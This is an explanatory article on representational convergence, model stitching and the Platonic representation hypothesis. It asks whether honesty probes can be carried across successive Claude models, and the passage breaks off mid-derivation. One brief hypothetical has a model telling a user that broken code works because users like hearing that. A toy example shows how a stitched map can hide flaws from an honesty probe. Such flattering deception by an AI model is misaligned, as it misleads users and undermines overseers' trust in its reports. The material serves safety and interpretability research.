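# Representational convergence between neural networks and the translation of concepts from one model generation to the next

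## The question and the terms it needs

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Two networks that started with different random weights, and perhaps learned from different data, may both place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "invoice", each in its own internal coordinates. This tendency bears on a practical problem in AI safety, which is whether a developer can transfer something it found in one model, or taught that model, to its successor.

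Suppose a developer has spent months getting a language model to report honestly what it takes to be true, or has at least found where the model represents whether a statement is true, so that a small program can read the answer from there without asking the model. Then a new model replaces the old one. The new model may well represent the same thing somewhere, but nobody knows where, and its training may not have produced the same honest habits. If the two models are similar enough internally, a simple mathematical map might locate the old concept in the new network; otherwise, the developer has to repeat the work.

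It would start again often. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put out new ones on twelve separate days between February and November 2026:

| Line of models | Releases in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opus | 4.6 (5 February), 4.7 (16 April), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 July), 5.5 (22 September) |
| Sonnet | 4.6 (17 February), 5 (30 June), 5.5 (28 September) |
| Haiku | 5.5 (7 October) |
| Fable and Mythos | 5 (9 June), 5.1 (1 September), 5.2 (9 November) |

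Most of these dates are inferences, made by counting back one year from the earliest retirement date listed for each model in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The table omits Mythos Preview, which has no retirement date. The inferred dates are correct wherever they can be checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) is dated 30 June, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and a Vietnamese news report, Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, gives the same dates as the table for all three 5.5 models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were still the newest models in early December. They count as one release because, according to Anthropic, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

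The Opus models came out six to ten weeks apart. Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 in January 2027 and recommends Opus 5.5 as its replacement, skipping four models in the same line. A developer that wanted to translate a concept from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 would have to choose between translating it through each successive model, in five steps that each add their own error, and translating it directly across the larger gap. Either way, both models in a translation must process the same inputs, so the old one must still exist somewhere. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) for the long term, so such translations will remain possible inside the company.

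### Representations, probes and maps

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the whole network as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, where L is the number of layers. The representation of an input at layer l is the vector of numbers that the first l layers produce from it. The representations of N inputs, each with D numbers, form a table of N rows and D columns. Comparing two models means comparing their tables for the same inputs in the same order.

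Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes the comparison more convenient. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so x becomes x + g(x). The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, and in experiments on language models "the representation at layer 20" usually means the residual stream after the twentieth layer.

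A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or naming a city. The usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction, and that the vector reaches far along that direction only when the property is present. This assumption makes the standard tools simple, but some features may have a more complicated shape.

One of these tools is the probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a representation. Take a toy model whose representations have only two numbers. For "Paris is in France" the model produces (3, 1), and for "Paris is in Peru" it produces (1, 2). A probe for truth has a weight for each number, here 2 and −1, and an offset, here −3. It multiplies, adds up and looks at the sign:

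- Paris is in France: 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 3 = 2, so "true"
- Paris is in Peru: 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 − 3 = −3, so "false"

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.05 that the sentence is true. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers and gets its weights from labelled examples.

Suppose a successor model represents the same two sentences as (3, 3) and (2, 1). The old probe scores both 0, so it cannot classify either. The successor has lost no information, because its representation is just the old one after a quarter turn and a shift. The rule (x, y) → (y, 4 − x) recovers the old points, (3, 1) and (1, 2), on which the old probe works as before. Combining the rule with the old probe gives a new probe with weights of 1 and 2 and an offset of −7. It reads the successor directly and produces the same scores, 2 and −3, without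 anyone having labelled a sentence for the successor.

The rule in this example is an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. According to Klabunde and colleagues, affine maps are the most general family that researchers usually consider when they ask whether two representations are equivalent. These maps generally don't preserve distances or angles, so two models can be perfectly translatable and still look rather different on a score that compares distances.

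This flexibility also makes a good fit easy to get. In two dimensions, an affine map can carry any three points exactly onto any other three, provided that neither set lies on a line, so a perfect fit on three sentences would be no evidence that two representations are similar. Klabunde and colleagues report a general version of this problem, which Kornblith and colleagues had raised earlier. When the vectors have more dimensions than there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps treats any two full-rank representations as equivalent. Full rank here means that no input's vector is a weighted sum of the others. When vectors are thousands of numbers long, a fitted map should therefore be judged only on inputs that were not used to fit it.

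A probe only reads the representation, whereas a steering vector is a direction added to it while the model is running, in order to change what the model does. Adding (2, −2) to the old model's vector for "Paris is in Peru" gives (3, 0), which the probe scores at 3, as true. The probe's score doesn't show whether the model will then behave as though Paris were in Peru, because that depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector. An affine map transforms a steering vector by its matrix alone, because the vector is a difference between two positions and the shift cancels out. In the toy successor, (2, −2) becomes (2, 2).

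### Three kinds of successor

"The next model" can mean quite different things, and how much a successor shares with its predecessor depends on which of them it is.

The easiest case is a further-trained copy, where the developer continues training a finished model on new data or towards new behaviour. Before the extra training starts, the two models are identical, so the right map between them is the identity. Researchers then need to measure how far the extra training has moved the representations. A probe trained on the original model may still work on the copy without translation, but this isn't evidence of convergence, because the two models never learned separately.

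A larger sibling is a network with more parameters, trained on the same data as the smaller one. It normally starts from its own random weights, so nothing aligns its coordinates with the smaller model's. Its vectors also usually have more dimensions, in which case a map from the large model to the small one has to discard some of them, and a map in the other direction can't cover them all. Much of any similarity between the two models may come from training on the same text.

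A developer may also train a new model from scratch, changing the data, the architecture and the way it splits text into tokens all at once. Translating concepts from the old model to the new one then depends almost entirely on convergence, because the two models share so little else. This case also matters most to a developer planning several generations ahead. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to gain time to improve the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a network normally begins from random weights. When the new network starts training, nothing that Anthropic has located inside its present models by then will be in a known place.

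Version numbers don't reliably show which kind of successor a release is. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as an upgrade, which could mean any of the three kinds. Similarly, an experiment in which a probe still works after some further training is evidence about copies, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence about new runs.

### True statements and honest reports

A statement is true if it matches the world. A report is honest, in the sense used here, if it matches what the model itself represents to be the case. An honest report can therefore be false. For example, a model whose training data ended in June may name someone who resigned in August as the current minister. A dishonest report can also be true. A model might represent a piece of code as broken but tell the user that it works, because users like to hear that, when the code does in fact work.

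The definition assumes that something in the network serves as "what the model takes to be the case". This is an empirical assumption that could be wrong, and a model may have no settled view on some questions.

The difference between what is true and what the model believes matters for probes because developers label the training sentences by the facts. For easy sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", the model's beliefs almost always match the facts, so a probe that tracks belief gives almost the same results as one that tracks truth. Only sentences the model is wrong about can distinguish the two probes. For those sentences, the developer has no answer key for the model's beliefs and needs some independent way to establish them.

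Replacing the model adds a further complication, because a successor with more knowledge should differ from its predecessor on whether some statements are true, and its outputs should reflect this if it is honest. A translated probe that reproduced the old model's verdict on every sentence would therefore be wrong, even though the transfer would look flawless. The translated probe must still measure whether the model treats a statement as true, but the results should be free to change.

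For now, developers can at least test each new model's behaviour afresh. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 had a lower overall rate of undesirable behaviour than Sonnet 4.6 in its safety assessments. Such tests are indispensable, but they only cover behaviour that somebody can score. Reading the representation is attractive because it might also work on questions where the tester doesn't know the answer.

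### The argument from convergence

The hope has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, translation saves labour by giving the developer a draft probe for the new model, which the developer then corrects with a few fresh labels. In the strong version, the developer can rely on the new model's reports because honesty has transferred along with the concepts. The strong version requires all five of the following steps, and none follows automatically from the ones before it.

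1. The two models' representations are similar. Given the same inputs, they put the same things close together and the same things far apart. The Platonic representation hypothesis, a conjecture of 2024 that capable networks are approaching one shared statistical picture of the world, would make such similarity the normal case.

2. The developer can fit a simple map between them on ordinary inputs. In practice this means running both models on a large pile of text, collecting the pairs of vectors, and choosing the matrix and the shift that make the translated vectors miss their targets by as little as possible. The text needs no labels of any kind, and this is where the saving would come from.

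3. The map carries the concepts that reports use, including what the model takes to be the case. A fit can be good on average and still lose something small. If the truth of a statement accounts for 2 per cent of the variation in the vectors, a map that reproduces 95 per cent of the variation could miss truth altogether, and the overall score would hardly show it.

4. The map still holds where nobody can check the answer, and for things that only the successor represents. There are two demands here. The developer fits the map on ordinary text but wants to use it on, for instance, a claim that ten thousand lines of code contain no hidden flaw, and those inputs may lie far from anything in the fitting set. Besides that, a more capable model may represent things for which its predecessor had no concept. Give the toy successor a third number with no counterpart in the old model, and the map back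 to two dimensions has nowhere to put it.

5. The successor's reports come from the translated concept and not from something correlated with it. The concept may be present in the new model, and the map may find it, while the model's answers have another source, such as a prediction of what the listener will believe. On every question that people can check, the two sources might give the same answer. A reporter that does answer from what the model represents goes by the name of direct translator in the literature on this problem. Measuring the similarity of representations cannot show that a successor is one, since, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, models with seemingly similar representations can still produce different outputs.

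## Joining two networks with a trained layer

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, which a score computed from two tables of vectors can't show. An experimenter connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, then checks whether the combined network still performs its task. Nearly all of the first experiments used image classifiers; stitching between language models came later.

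Take two trained networks, f and g, that sort photographs into classes. The procedure has five steps.

1. Cut f after some layer and keep the early part, f₁, which turns a photograph into a representation. This half is the sender.
2. Cut g at the corresponding layer and keep the later part, g₂, which turns a representation into an answer. This half is the receiver.
3. Put an affine map T(z) = Az + b between them. The composite network is h = g₂ ∘ T ∘ f₁.
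4. Freeze every weight in both halves and train only A and b.
5. Measure h on new photographs and compare its performance with that of g.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) calls the difference in error between h and g the stitching penalty. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing g's early layers with f's lowers accuracy by 3 points.

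The map has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself and make any sender look compatible. Bansal and her co-authors checked for this by stitching a network with random weights into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the affine layer was not learning the task by itself. Some map is still necessary, because even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail if connected directly.

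### What the first stitches showed

Stitching layers first appeared in the work of Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They tried three senders with a similar structure. One had learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one from a mixture of both. When they passed the sender's vectors on unchanged, the composite got more than 99 per cent of images wrong. A trained stitch gave these error rates, against 43 per cent for AlexNet itself:

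| Stitched at | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first layers are interchangeable whatever data the sender was trained on. By the fifth layer, the Places sender is much less useful, while the mixed sender is still close to the ImageNet one, so most of the extra loss seems to come from the training data. If a developer changes the data between two models, the deeper layers are therefore likely to be harder to translate.

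Bansal and her co-authors asked the broader question of whether all good networks are alike inside. At one extreme, the "snowflakes" scenario, each training run ends with its own incompatible internals. At the other, the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Their results favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using several architectures. They could stitch the two networks in a pair together at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy.

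A harder test is to stitch together networks trained in different ways. Supervised training gives a network the correct label for each image, whereas self-supervised training uses the images alone and adds a simple classifier at the end. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks from three self-supervised methods into a supervised one, all trained on ImageNet, and again found good performance at every layer.

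In a smaller version of this test on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3 per cent. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that compares two models' full patterns of similarity between inputs, varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across the layers of the same networks. Bansal and colleagues think stitching is the better measure here. Appending a thousand random numbers to every vector would lower CKA, but a stitch could discard them. They acknowledge that a stitching result always depends on the task.

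In the same work, a representation learned from 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000 when stitched into it. Wider networks also improved narrower ones, but not the other way round. This is encouraging, because a developer who reads a new model with an old model's tools is feeding a stronger representation into tools built for a weaker one.

In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained a sender only to tell animals from objects and stitched it into a network that had to distinguish all ten classes. The first half of the sender's layers worked as well as the receiver's own, but the later layers did not. The sender had therefore partly lost the finer distinctions in its later layers, or at least no longer held them in a form that an affine map could recover.

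Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) independently matched pairs of convolutional networks that differed only in their initial weights, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They used three architectures and matched every pair they tried. The worst stitch, after the first layer of ResNet-20, kept 80 per cent of the receiver's accuracy. They also named the two kinds of similarity that the CKA result had separated. Representational similarity concerns the geometry of the vectors, and functional similarity concerns whether one network can do its task with the other's vectors.

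### Task loss and direct matching

An experimenter can choose A and b in two ways, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks.

Task-loss matching runs labelled images through the whole composite and adjusts A and b until the final answers are as good as possible. It minimises the average of

loss( g₂(A f₁(x) + b), y )

over images x with labels y. Direct matching ignores the answers and makes the translated vector land where the receiver's own early layers, g₁, would have put it. It minimises the average of

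‖A f₁(x) + b − g₁(x)‖.

With squared distances, this is ordinary least squares. It has an exact solution and needs no labels, which is why the argument from convergence relies on this kind of map. But most of the evidence from stitching comes from task-loss matching.

In a separate experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi had already fitted maps that compensated for turning an image upside down. From AlexNet's third layer onwards, maps trained on the task classified much better than maps fitted to the vectors themselves, even though the fitted maps reproduced those vectors more closely. Csiszárik and colleagues found the same pattern between networks. Maps fitted to the vectors worked fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several where maps trained on the task succeeded.

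Direct matching may be too strict, since it penalises errors in parts of the vector that the later layers never use. Alternatively, training on the task may find vectors that produce the right answers without resembling anything the receiver normally processes.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) gave the first strong hint of this in *Model Stitching*. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small image networks, at every combination of layers rather than only the corresponding ones. A late layer of the sender could replace almost any earlier layer of the receiver, although they had expected each layer to match only one or two neighbours. Replacing a later layer with an earlier one generally failed. Perhaps the late layers keep nearly all the detail of the image, or perhaps the stitch only has to pass on the class, which a late layer can supply. Hernandez and colleagues also suggested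 that the stitch might be "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic vectors, but their numerical test of this was inconclusive.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a more direct test in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, using ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers that they trained on CIFAR-10. They first checked whether each method rated a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network, as any similarity measure should. Direct matching picked the right layer every time, while task-loss matching did so in 64 per cent of cases for the ResNets and 24 per cent for the transformers.

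To find out why, they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal representations from abnormal ones. In most cases the detector could completely separate the output of task-trained stitches from normal activity, even though the composite network still classified images very well. The abnormality appeared even in some stitches from a layer to itself. Training had started from the identity map, which was already a perfect translation, and moved away from it because doing so improved the score. By contrast, when direct matching indicated high similarity, the vectors it translated looked normal.

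Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether direct matching detects the loss of information that a probe could use. They removed more and more dimensions from a representation and compared the drop in probe accuracy with the drop in the stitched network's performance. The two drops had a rank correlation of between 0.86 and 0.92 across six combinations of dataset and architecture. The probes predicted image classes, though, so this doesn't establish that direct matching would detect the loss of a subtler property.

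Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested an extreme case of the objection. They trained a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits and a sender to name the colour of patches with no digit in them. Then they paired each of ten colours with a digit and trained a stitch on the patches. The receiver alone scored 99.0 per cent on digits, and the composite scored 100 per cent on colours at every layer they tried, even though its input contained no information about shapes.

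They even succeeded without a sender, by generating ten clusters of random vectors, one for each class, and stitching those into a digit classifier. The stitch therefore needs only ten separable groups of vectors and, for each digit, a point where the receiver outputs that digit. When the vectors have many dimensions, an affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten points, just as it can send the corners of a triangle to any three points in a plane.

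Researchers would not normally train a stitch on blank patches to compare digit classifiers, but Smith and colleagues did so deliberately. In their more conventional experiments, the images contained both a digit and a matching background colour, and a sender trained to use only colour also stitched perfectly into a receiver trained to use only shape. Some information about shape could have leaked through the sender in those experiments, but blank patches ruled this out. Together, the experiments make it hard to infer a shared representation from a successful task-trained stitch.

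The problem is even simpler when the receiver is a probe, such as the old model's truth probe, with weights w and offset c. The stitched score is w·(Az + b) + c, which is another linear function of z, with weights Aᵀw. If w isn't zero, training can reach any linear probe by adjusting A and b. So a developer who fits the map with truth labels is training a new probe, and the old one contributes nothing. If the new probe worked, it would show that the labels are linearly readable in the new model, but not that the old probe had transferred.

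Failure is more informative than success. According to Balogh and Jelasity, a poor result from task-loss matching is good evidence that two representations are functionally different, because the method can succeed even when they are. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, because training may have missed a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results by starting from the least-squares solution, so a failure is stronger evidence when training starts there.

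### A stitch that works and loses the point

Suppose an old model represents a computer program with two numbers. The first is 1 if the program passes its tests, and the second is 1 if the program contains a flaw. The model's later layers predict the test result from the first number. Its developer has also built an honesty probe, which reports a flaw when the second number is above 0.5.

A successor represents the same two facts in other coordinates. The developer wants to translate its vectors (u, v) back and keep using the old probe. Here are two candidate maps:

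- Faithful map: (u, v) → (v/2, u/2)
- Task-trained stitch: (u, v) → (v/2, 1 − v/2)

| Program | New model | Old model | Faithful map | Task-trained stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, passes | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Flawed, passes | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Flawed, fails | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Sound, fails because the test is wrong | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

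Both maps predict every test result correctly, so their stitching penalty is zero. Training on test results doesn't favor either map, because the second number doesn't affect the loss. But the task-trained stitch maps the flawed program that passes its tests to the same point as the sound program that passes, so the honesty probe detects no flaw. The probe also flags the sound program that fails as flawed. It therefore measures only the test result, which the developer could have looked up anyway.

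A detector for abnormal vectors would not raise an alarm either, since the old model produces each of the stitch's vectors for some program. In this respect the toy case is worse than what Balogh and Jelasity found.

Direct matching does better: when fitted on the first three programs, it returns the faithful map, which places the fourth correctly. However, it needs the second or the fourth program to do so. If the developer's examples include only sound programs that pass and flawed programs that fail, both maps fit the old vectors exactly, so the data must contain cases where the checkable fact and the hidden one differ. But nobody has to know which cases those are, because direct matching uses the old model's vectors in place of labels.

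### Stitching both ways

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar for a task when neither adds information about the correct answer once the other is known. They prove that this holds exactly when a perfect stitch exists in each direction, assuming that the receivers make the best possible use of their input.

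Stitching in one direction isn't enough to compare two layers, even within a single network. A network's fifth layer is computed from its fourth, so the fifth layer is itself a perfect stitch from the fourth to the fifth. But if it discards information the task needs, no stitch from the fifth back to the fourth can recover it. This would also explain some of the asymmetry that Bansal and colleagues observed. Almudévar and Ortega suggest stitching in both directions, dividing each stitched network's accuracy by its receiver's, and using the lower ratio as the score.

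Two-way stitching wouldn't fix the honesty probe, though. In the toy case, a stitch from the old model to the new one can also predict every test result while ignoring flaws. The two models are functionally similar for predicting tests, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any other task.

Almudévar and Ortega show that similarity on a fine-grained task guarantees similarity on every coarser task derived from it. If two models are similar for sorting programs into all four rows of the table, they are also similar for predicting test results. Similarity on the coarser task does not guarantee similarity on the finer one, and an honest report usually depends on the finer distinction. Training the stitch on the four-way task would force it to preserve information about the hidden flaw, but this requires labels for hidden flaws, which the developer was hoping to do without.

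At the far end of this scale, the task is to reconstruct the whole input. Almudévar and Ortega equate functional similarity on this task with representational similarity. Representational similarity is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for functional similarity on any task that is a fixed function of the input. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives a related bound on the error after stitching, which depends on how well the two representations' similarity patterns align. Both results support inferring successful stitching from similar representations, but not the reverse.

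The guarantee is also weaker than it may seem if the stitch can be any function. The raw text of a program would then count as similar to any representation from which the text could be reconstructed, but no simple probe can find a hidden flaw in raw text. Almudévar and Ortega address this by defining similarity relative to a limited family of maps. For transferring a linear probe from one model to another, the relevant family is the affine maps.

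Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, test whether the receiver ignores the same differences between images as the sender. They start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. They train the stitch on such images, using the receiver's own response to each as the target, and then test it on real photographs. If the receiver also represents the adjusted noise like the photograph, the stitch learns the right correspondence. If the receiver is sensitive to something that the sender ignores, it responds differently to the two images, and the stitch learns a less accurate correspondence.

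The method works only if the target comes from the receiver, because a label copied from the original photograph would be the same whether or not the receiver could tell the images apart. With suitable targets, the method reduced false matches between networks that rely on different cues. It also showed that networks trained to resist adversarial images (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching results had suggested.

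The altered inputs are useful to a developer because they can break a coincidence in the ordinary data. Suppose the successor no longer represented flaws, and every flawed program in the fitting set also failed its tests. Direct matching would look perfect. An input with the same representation in the new model but a different flaw status in the old one would expose the loss, provided the developer compared the old model's internal vectors and not only its predicted test results. Such inputs are harder to produce for programs than for photographs, because text can't change by a fraction of a character. Athanasiadis and colleagues also look only for distinctions that the sender has lost, so a developer would need a second run with the roles reversed to find what the new model represents and the old one ignored.

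## The Platonic representation hypothesis of 2024

Most of the stitching experiments compared image networks of similar design. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a bolder claim that covers text as well as images. They argue that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities (types of data, such as text, images or sound) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

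Huh and colleagues use "reality" to mean the joint distribution over the events in the world that generate the data, or roughly, what happens and how often different things happen together. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about the same dog are two partial records of one event. Huh and colleagues expect a model that learns from enough such records to represent this distribution. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things on a wall. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows and the models are the prisoners.

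The hypothesis goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all good networks are alike. Networks could be alike because they share a bias or a mistake, but Huh and colleagues think the common representation reflects the world. They also describe a trend in which bigger and better models are more similar, so the hypothesis can hold even if today's models are not very similar. If they are right, translating concepts between models should get easier with each generation. They expect a simple function to be enough to translate one aligned representation into another.

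### Counting shared neighbours

To measure the trend, they mostly used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i in a set of n, find the k items whose vectors lie closest to it in model A, and call this set A(i). Do the same in model B to get B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

It ranges from 0 to 1. A small example that can be calculated by hand uses two models that represent each of five words by a single number, with k = 2.

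| Word | Number in A | Number in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 2 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| wolf | 1 | 5 | dog, cat | dog, invoice | 1 of 2 |
| cat | 3 | 0 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| receipt | 10 | 10 | invoice, cat | invoice, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| invoice | 12 | 9 | receipt, cat | receipt, wolf | 1 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7. Random neighbours would give an average score of 0.5, which is high because each word has only four possible neighbours. The chance level is k/(n − 1), so it falls quickly as the set grows.

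The score doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours or on their distances. If model A had placed "receipt" at 1,000 and "invoice" at 1,002, every word would have kept the same two neighbours. The original and stretched versions of A therefore score a perfect 1 against each other, although no affine map turns one into the other, because a map that leaves the three animals where they are has to leave "receipt" at 10. Two models related by an affine map can also score below 1, since the map may change which items are neighbours. The score is evidence that a translation might work, but it doesn't test whether one does.

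Huh and colleagues chose the mutual nearest-neighbour metric after centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once, had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict because it may not matter exactly how similar a model makes two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they varied the number of neighbours in a related score, the trend between language and vision models was clearer for small neighbourhoods than for large ones. Their evidence was therefore about local agreement, although the hypothesis is about a whole statistical model.

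### Seventy-eight vision models, then photographs and captions

In the first experiment they compared 78 vision models by computing the score, with k = 10, for pairs of models on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365. They also measured how useful each model's representations were for 19 other classification tasks by training a simple classifier on top of them. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and averaged the scores within each group.

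Models had more similar representations in the groups that solved more tasks. Models that did well on most tasks formed a tight cluster, and the weaker ones were more scattered.

The mix of models makes this result harder to interpret. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets (a standard type of image network) trained by one family of methods on dozens of different image collections, many of them synthetic. A network trained only on computer-generated patterns will probably be bad at real tasks, and it may also represent photographs of real places in an unusual way. Some of the disagreement among weak models could therefore come from their unusual training data, which would make it weaker evidence of what happens when a developer replaces one competent model with a better one.

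In the second and best-known experiment, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. They treated each picture and its caption as one item. A vision model's neighbours are pictures and a language model's are captions, so the score measures whether pictures that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and all had learned from text alone.

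Language models that were better at predicting a sample of web text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 also tended to do better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

But the score only reached 0.16. With k = 10, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models on average. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

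Several choices affected the alignment score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The paper compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, which can only raise the result. It also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each caption, and found no strong sign of agreement when it used only the last token's vector. This matters for transferring a probe, because a probe reads from a particular place in the network, and the models may not agree there. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later argued that network size also distorts alignment scores.

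CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, aligned more closely with the language models than the other vision models did. Its alignment fell after it was fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. Training a general model for a narrower task can evidently reduce convergence.

Comparing image models with text models is a deliberately severe test, because models trained on the same dataset may agree because they have picked up the same quirks. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, agreement between models trained on entirely different types of data is stronger evidence that they have found something in the world behind the data. The same article reports an objection from Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who has advised three of the hypothesis's four authors. He notes that the Wikipedia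 pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while much of what people see is hard to put into words.

The 0.16 figure is for a language model and a vision model, so it is the wrong one for a developer to plan with when comparing an old language model with a new one. Two language models trained on much the same text may well have far more similar representations.

### Why networks might converge

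Training searches a family of functions for the one with the lowest average loss on the data, usually with some preference for simple functions. Huh and colleagues see a reason for convergence in each part of this process.

Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more data and more tasks leaves fewer representations with which a model can succeed. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet already amounts to a huge number of tasks. This argument is plausible, but it only covers distinctions that the tasks require. If no training task depends on the difference between what is true and what most people would say, the argument gives no reason to expect two models to represent that difference in the same way, or at all.

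If there is a single best solution, larger models also have a better chance of reaching it. Two small networks may both be unable to express it and end up with different approximations, whereas two large ones can both get close. Huh and colleagues explicitly assume that a globally optimal representation exists.

Even under both of these pressures, two large networks could give identical answers but work quite differently inside, because a billion-parameter network can have many needlessly complicated solutions. The argument for convergence therefore also relies on a bias towards simplicity. Developers often add such a bias on purpose, for example by penalising large weights, but networks also tend to find simple fits without any penalty. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger with size, which would leave large networks with fewer possible solutions.

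What counts as simple depends on the architecture and training method, though, and most developers use similar ones. Networks with the same biases would tend to learn similar representations whether or not the simplest fit is also the true one.

### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

Huh and colleagues also derive what the common representation would be for one class of models in an idealised world. The derivation yields the kind of map a developer wants, and it's easy to see where it stops applying.

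"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" treats the world as a sequence of discrete events. The model receives only observations of these events, such as images. It learns by contrastive training to distinguish positive pairs, which are observations that occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, which are observations drawn independently. The model maps each observation x to a vector f(x) and scores a pair by the inner product ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩, which multiplies the matching entries and adds them up.

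Write P(a, b) for the probability of drawing a and b as a positive pair, P(a)P(b) for the probability of drawing them as a negative pair, and p for the share of positive pairs in training. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the pair is positive are

log [ p P(a, b) / ((1 − p) P(a) P(b)) ] = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + log [ p / (1 − p) ].

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative if less often. The last term is the same for every pair. A standard contrastive loss is lowest when the model's score equals the log-odds, so a perfectly trained model has

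⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c.

The model's kernel is the table of inner products for all pairs. In this idealised case, it contains only co-occurrence statistics and a constant.

However, not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that the PMI table, with a suitable constant added, can be one if each event co-occurs with itself strongly enough and the values for different events lie close together. They admit that this condition is somewhat strict, but models can converge without exact equality.

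Extending the argument from one modality to all of them requires observations to map one-to-one onto events. Each event must produce exactly one image, no two events can produce the same image, and the same must hold for text. Images and text would then be different labels for the same events. Relabelling events doesn't change how often they occur together, so the PMI table would be the same for images, text and the events themselves.

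So two such models, one trained on images and one on text, have kernels that differ by a constant at most. The constant cancels when one computes distances, because

‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b),

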